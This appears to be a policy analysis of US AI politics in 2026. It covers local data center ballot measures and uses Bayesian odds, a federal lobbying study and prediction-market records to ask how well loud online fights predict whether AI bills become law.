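Local votes on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI systems, give clearer evidence of public feeling than the congressional races do. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 measures, and 40 went against the industry. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

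*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) describes what the measures would do. Ohio had 21 of them. Conneaut, Defiance and two other Ohio communities banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, banned them outright. One Wisconsin community now requires voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million. The industry was defeated on 40 measures, but not all of those results are binding, because several of the seven measures in Illinois and the one in New Jersey were advisory.

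The places that voted were not a random sample, because measures reached the ballot mostly where a project was in dispute and opponents had already organized. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* that the state had that many before the election. But the margins are hard to dismiss. In Wilmington, Ohio, city leaders asked voters to rezone four parcels for data centers, and roughly 80% said no to all four, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. No party label appeared beside the question, and Wilmington and many of the other Ohio towns are in counties that usually vote Republican, so the Democratic swing explains little of the 80% vote there.

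Nobody has counted posts by subject, but the online factions probably did not argue most about data centers. The most viewed AI thread of the autumn was about human extinction, and on X the Tech Right and AI Safety camps have argued mainly about frontier models, regulatory capture and China. Curi (2026) found in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the ads these camps funded in nearly 50 races, through Leading the Future and Public First, largely avoided the subject of AI. The ads barely mentioned preemption, although Leading the Future was formed to promote it.

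The AI Populists came closest, since a moratorium on data centers is their main tool, and many MAGA Populists fought on the same side locally. Both camps argue less on X than the others do. Residents worried mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land, according to Trapnell, and would have objected to some of the same things in an aluminum smelter. Their votes are not evidence of support for audits of frontier models or for a pause in AI development.

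The federal fight over state AI laws hardly touched data centers. In his December 2025 order, Trump told his advisers that the preemption bill they were drafting should not override state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Data centers divide the parties in Congress more than they seem to divide voters. On Newsweek's five-point scale, where five is most favorable to the industry, Republican members averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

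## How well online loudness predicts policy

Voters rejected data centers in nearly every local measure in November 2026, although the online camps probably argued more about other subjects. One mismatch is little evidence of how well online loudness predicts policy. Measuring that would require comparing AI bills that set off a large online fight with AI bills that did not, and nobody has done this. Bill counts, a study of lobbying and some old prediction markets allow only a rough estimate. By that estimate, a large online fight is weak evidence about whether a bill will pass, and the president's position or the bill's progress through the legislature is much stronger evidence.

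### A prior and a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move a forecast. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The prior odds are the forecaster's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. For a large online fight over a bill, the likelihood ratio is the share of enacted bills that had such a fight divided by the share of failed bills that had one. A ratio above 1 raises the forecaster's odds that the bill will be enacted, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

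A sensible starting estimate of an AI bill's chance of becoming law is the share of introduced AI bills that do. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 634 AI bills in US states in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 did. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect private companies' AI, and includes bills that had passed but had not yet been signed.

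| Bills counted | Introduced | Enacted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI bills, 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16% |
| All AI bills, 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Bills affecting private companies' AI, 2025 | 210 | 20 | 9.5% |

The share of state AI bills that become law will probably be lower in 2026. Engine, a group that lobbies for startups, puts the number of bills at more than 1,500 in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Babwah Brennen counted 109 AI laws by July 1 in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). If states add as many laws in the second half of 2026 as they did in the second half of 2025, just under 10% of the bills will have passed.

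The best starting estimate of a bill's chance of passing also depends on the kind of bill and the state. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reports that only 26 of the AI laws passed in 2025 directly regulated AI companies. That is 2% of all the AI bills introduced, but many of those bills were about something else, so 2% is not the pass rate for bills that regulate AI companies. The 9.5% figure is a better starting point for a bill like SB 1047. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) found that Texas passed more than a quarter of its 41 AI bills, while New York passed only a few of its 76.

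Suppose a forecaster knows only that a US state legislator introduced an AI bill. The 2025 figures give prior odds of 144 to 1,064, or 0.135. The forecaster then learns that the bill is the subject of a large online fight. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio for such a fight, so all the ratios in the next table are assumptions.

| Assumed likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance that the bill becomes law |
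|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.135 | 12% |
| 1.8 | 0.24 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 29% |

Even if online fights were three times as common over bills that pass, a bill with a fight would still probably fail.

A few cases could change the ratio a lot. Suppose 20 of the 1,208 bills had a large online fight. If four of the 20 became law, the ratio would be about 1.8. If only two did, it would be about 0.8, meaning a large online fight was associated with a slightly lower chance of passage.

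### Evidence from a random sample of issues

The ratio of 1.8 in the table comes from the best available data on attention and policy change, which cover federal lobbying, not AI. To avoid studying only famous fights, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, drew a random sample of organizations from federal lobbying records, weighted toward active lobbyists. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, ranging in prominence from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing facilities. The researchers followed each issue for four years.

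Existing policy stayed in place on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Policy had changed on the other 40 by then, significantly on 27 and modestly on 13. On 62 issues, lobbying began before the researchers' first two-year study period and continued after it.

The researchers also recorded how much attention each issue got from the news media and government, and whether the president's administration took a side. Their counts are enough to calculate likelihood ratios for a significant policy change within four years.

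| What was true of the issue | Issues | Significant change | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high attention | 34 | 14 | 1.8 |
| The administration pushed for change | 12 | 8 | 5.3 |
| The administration defended existing policy | 18 | 3 | 0.5 |

High attention was about 1.8 times as common among issues with a significant policy change (14 of 27, or 52%) as among the others (20 of 71, or 28%). The link between attention and change was not statistically significant, so the true ratio could be 1. Attention may also sometimes follow the prospect of change. Three of the four very prominent issues on which policy changed significantly were major presidential initiatives, and the president's involvement probably attracted the coverage. A forecaster who already knows the president's position should therefore not multiply by both ratios.

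These data predate Twitter, and news coverage is a rough stand-in for social media posts. They also record whether policy changed, but not whether it changed in the direction the loudest side wanted.

### Bills with little argument

The AI bills that Newsom signed in September 2024 are a natural comparison for SB 1047. The law firm Linklaters lists them by subject, and the table shows some of them.

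| Subject | Bills | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Election content | AB 2355, AB 2655, AB 2839 | Require disclosure of AI in political ads, make platforms remove some deceptive content, and restrict deceptive election deepfakes |
| Performers' replicas | AB 1836, AB 2602 | Require consent from a dead performer's estate, and informed consent in contracts with living performers |
| Sexual deepfakes | AB 1831, SB 1381, SB 981 | Extend child pornography law to AI-made images, and make social media platforms offer a way to report sexual deepfakes |
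| Labeling AI content | SB 942 | Makes AI services with more than a million monthly users offer a detection tool, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation |

These bills had other advantages. The performers' bills addressed concerns from the 2023 Hollywood strike, and Newsom signed them at the headquarters of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Newsom signs bills offering AI protections for actors* (2024). The well-organized union wanted a specific contract rule that put little burden on AI developers. The sexual deepfake bills had hardly any public opponents. Nationwide, deepfake bills were the largest group of AI bills that governors signed the following year, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025).

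The election bills drew some attention online. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared an altered video of Vice President Kamala Harris on X, and Newsom replied there that he would soon sign a bill against such videos. He did so on September 17. ABC News' *California governor signs laws to crack down on election deepfakes* reported that one of the laws took effect immediately and covered the 120 days before an election and the 60 days after it. The judge suspended that law two weeks later.

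The governor signed 17 or 18 AI bills, most of which drew little attention online, and vetoed one that drew a lot. This doesn't show that online attention kills bills, because the comparison includes only bills that reached the governor. Most AI bills die in the legislature, and most of those probably die without anyone posting about them. Leaving them out is as misleading as looking only at famous fights, because it makes quiet bills look more successful than they are.

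Studying only famous fights, such as the copyright blackout of 2012, makes protest look too effective. Bills also attract fights when they look likely to pass. The argument over SB 1047 intensified only after the state Senate had approved it. A forecaster who studied only famous bills would find that an unusually large share came close to becoming law, and might wrongly credit the posts.

A fair test would copy the method of the lobbying study. A researcher could draw 200 AI bills at random from a tracker, count the posts about each one up to a fixed stage, such as its first committee vote, and record which became law. Only a few of the 200 would attract a large online fight, so the researcher would probably need to add every heavily discussed bill and then correct for overrepresenting them.

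### The cases, scored

The next table scores the cases in this report. Nobody has counted posts for all of them, so the choice of the loudest camp is based mostly on press coverage. Both camps are listed for SB 1047 because it is unclear which was louder. Opponents dominated in the summer and supporters in the last weeks. Time is measured from when each fight became prominent.

| Fight | Loud camp | What it wanted | Within three months | After a year or more |
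|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI Safety | Six-month pause in training | No | No |
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Tech Right | Repeal | No | Yes, in January 2025 |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Tech Right | Veto | Yes | Partly; a milder law followed |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | AI Safety and Hollywood | Signature | No | Partly; a milder law followed |
| AI Action Plan, March 2025 | Artists | Copyright protection | No | No |
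| Ban on state AI laws, May 2025 | Opponents on left and right | Removal of the ban | Yes, 99–1 | Yes, though Trump's order put pressure on states |
| EU AI Act, July 2025 | European executives | Two-year pause | No | Mostly; 16-month delay for many high-risk uses |
| Trump's testing order, May 2026 | MAGA Populists and AI Safety | Compulsory tests | No | Too early |
| Coxon's thread, September 2026 | AI Safety | Binding limits on AI companies | No, as of early December | Too early |

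Within three months, the loud camp got what it wanted in two of nine cases. After a year or more, it had gotten at least part of what it wanted in five of the seven cases old enough to score, and everything it wanted in two of those seven.

Every camp looks more influential over a longer period because policy has more time to change. In the lobbying study, the number of issues with some policy change rose from 30 after two years to 40 after four, whether or not anyone had paid much attention to them. A loud camp's success after a year should therefore be compared with a quiet camp's success over the same year.

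It can also be hard to tell which event led to a policy. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order came two years after the veto of SB 1047 and ten days after Coxon's thread. Supporters of the bill can credit their earlier efforts, and people impressed by the thread can credit that instead, but the timing alone does not favor either explanation.

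Opponents of SB 1047 also won less than it seemed by 2025. In 2026 Illinois legislators passed a frontier model bill that requires yearly outside audits, which California and New York had left out of theirs, according to Babwah Brennen. Steptoe (2026) lists the Illinois bill among the laws enacted by August.

Both quick wins went to camps that wanted to stop something. The two complete wins after a year were a repeal and the defeat of a ban. None of the camps that wanted new duties or limits got them within three months. This fits the lobbying study's finding that existing policy usually survives, but the nine cases are a poor sample because they were chosen for being famous.

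### Other signs and their records

Lobbying filings show who cares about a bill, but the amount spent poorly predicts who will win. In the manuscript of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner and colleagues report that the side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions on 47%. According to the book's synopsis, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Rich groups usually face other rich groups, so their advantages cancel out. Large imbalances occurred on only 19 of the 98 issues. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on seven of those and won six, while challengers had it on 12 and got some change on five.

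Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that a small group of entrenched interests can get its preferences into policy even if total lobbying spending makes no difference. Existing policy may also reflect what those interests won years earlier.

**Officials and appointments.** Support from senior officials appears to matter more than money. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2015) reports from the published book that the side with more high-level government allies won 78% of the time. The manuscript gives 45% for what looks like the same comparison, based on 31 issues, so the figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast. The finding about the president's administration is safer, and it matches the AI cases, since Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. Nobody seems to have tested how well individual appointments,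 such as the choice of an AI adviser, predict policy.

A bill's progress through the legislature is strong evidence that it will become law. Newsom signed 82% of the bills that reached him in 2024, so the odds that he would sign a bill on his desk were about 4.6 to 1, roughly 34 times the odds for a newly introduced AI bill. The comparison is rough because the two rates cover different bills. The size of the majority is much weaker evidence. The Senate's final vote was 30–9 on SB 1047 and 29–8 on SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second.

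Polls showing that most Americans want AI regulation barely help predict whether a bill will pass. They have shown this throughout the period, while some bills passed and many more failed, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. The results of polls on a particular bill also depend on the wording, as they did in the two polls on SB 1047.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, correctly expected Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. Shortly before he decided, they put the chance of a veto at 77% (*Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047*, 2024). That left a 23% chance of the bill becoming law, with or without his signature, compared with the 82% implied by his usual record. To go from 82% to 23%, they must have treated what they knew about the bill as about 15 times more typical of a vetoed bill than of a signed one.

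Online noise was only part of what forum participants considered when they estimated whether Newsom would veto the bill. In the thread *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant started from a veto rate of about 15% and asked why anyone would go much higher. Another, who put the chance at 80%, answered that the bill was unusually controversial and that Nancy Pelosi's opposition to a state bill was a big deal. Others mentioned Newsom's national ambitions. Participants counted controversy against the bill, but they gave much of the weight to Pelosi's opposition and Newsom's career.

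The forecasting site Metaculus has a less useful record. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) shows a final forecast of 1% from 118 forecasters, but the question closed a day after the veto, so the final figure is weak evidence that they predicted it.

The Brier score measures a forecast's error by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table gives Brier scores for four Manifold estimates, including two from early versions of *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025*.

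| Question | Traders' estimate | Became law? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, in September 2024 | 23% | No | 0.05 |
| SB 942 on labeling AI content, in September 2024 | 61% | Yes | 0.15 |
| A California AI safety bill, during 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| A New York AI safety bill, during 2025 | 24% | Yes, if the RAISE Act counts | 0.58 |

The four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Four forecasts are too few to judge these markets' accuracy, and the 2025 markets had few traders and outcomes that were still months away. But in both 2025 cases, traders underestimated the chances of the milder safety bills that followed SB 1047. On federal preemption, snapshots of Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027* show that traders lowered the chance from 38% in late 2025 to 24% in early 2026. No such law had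 passed by early December.

**Similar laws in other states.** When two states have passed a law, other states often follow, but any single bill may still be unlikely to pass. California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In the first half of 2026, 14 states did so, eight with Republican governments and six with Democratic ones. Legislators had introduced more than 100 such bills, so fewer than 14% had passed, about the usual rate for AI bills.

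Laws on frontier models spread more slowly. Besides Illinois, only Connecticut adopted any such provisions in the first half of 2026, and it adopted only the whistleblower protections. Protections against algorithmic discrimination fared worse. Colorado's legislators cut back the state's broad 2024 law before other states had copied it, and Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of such protections.
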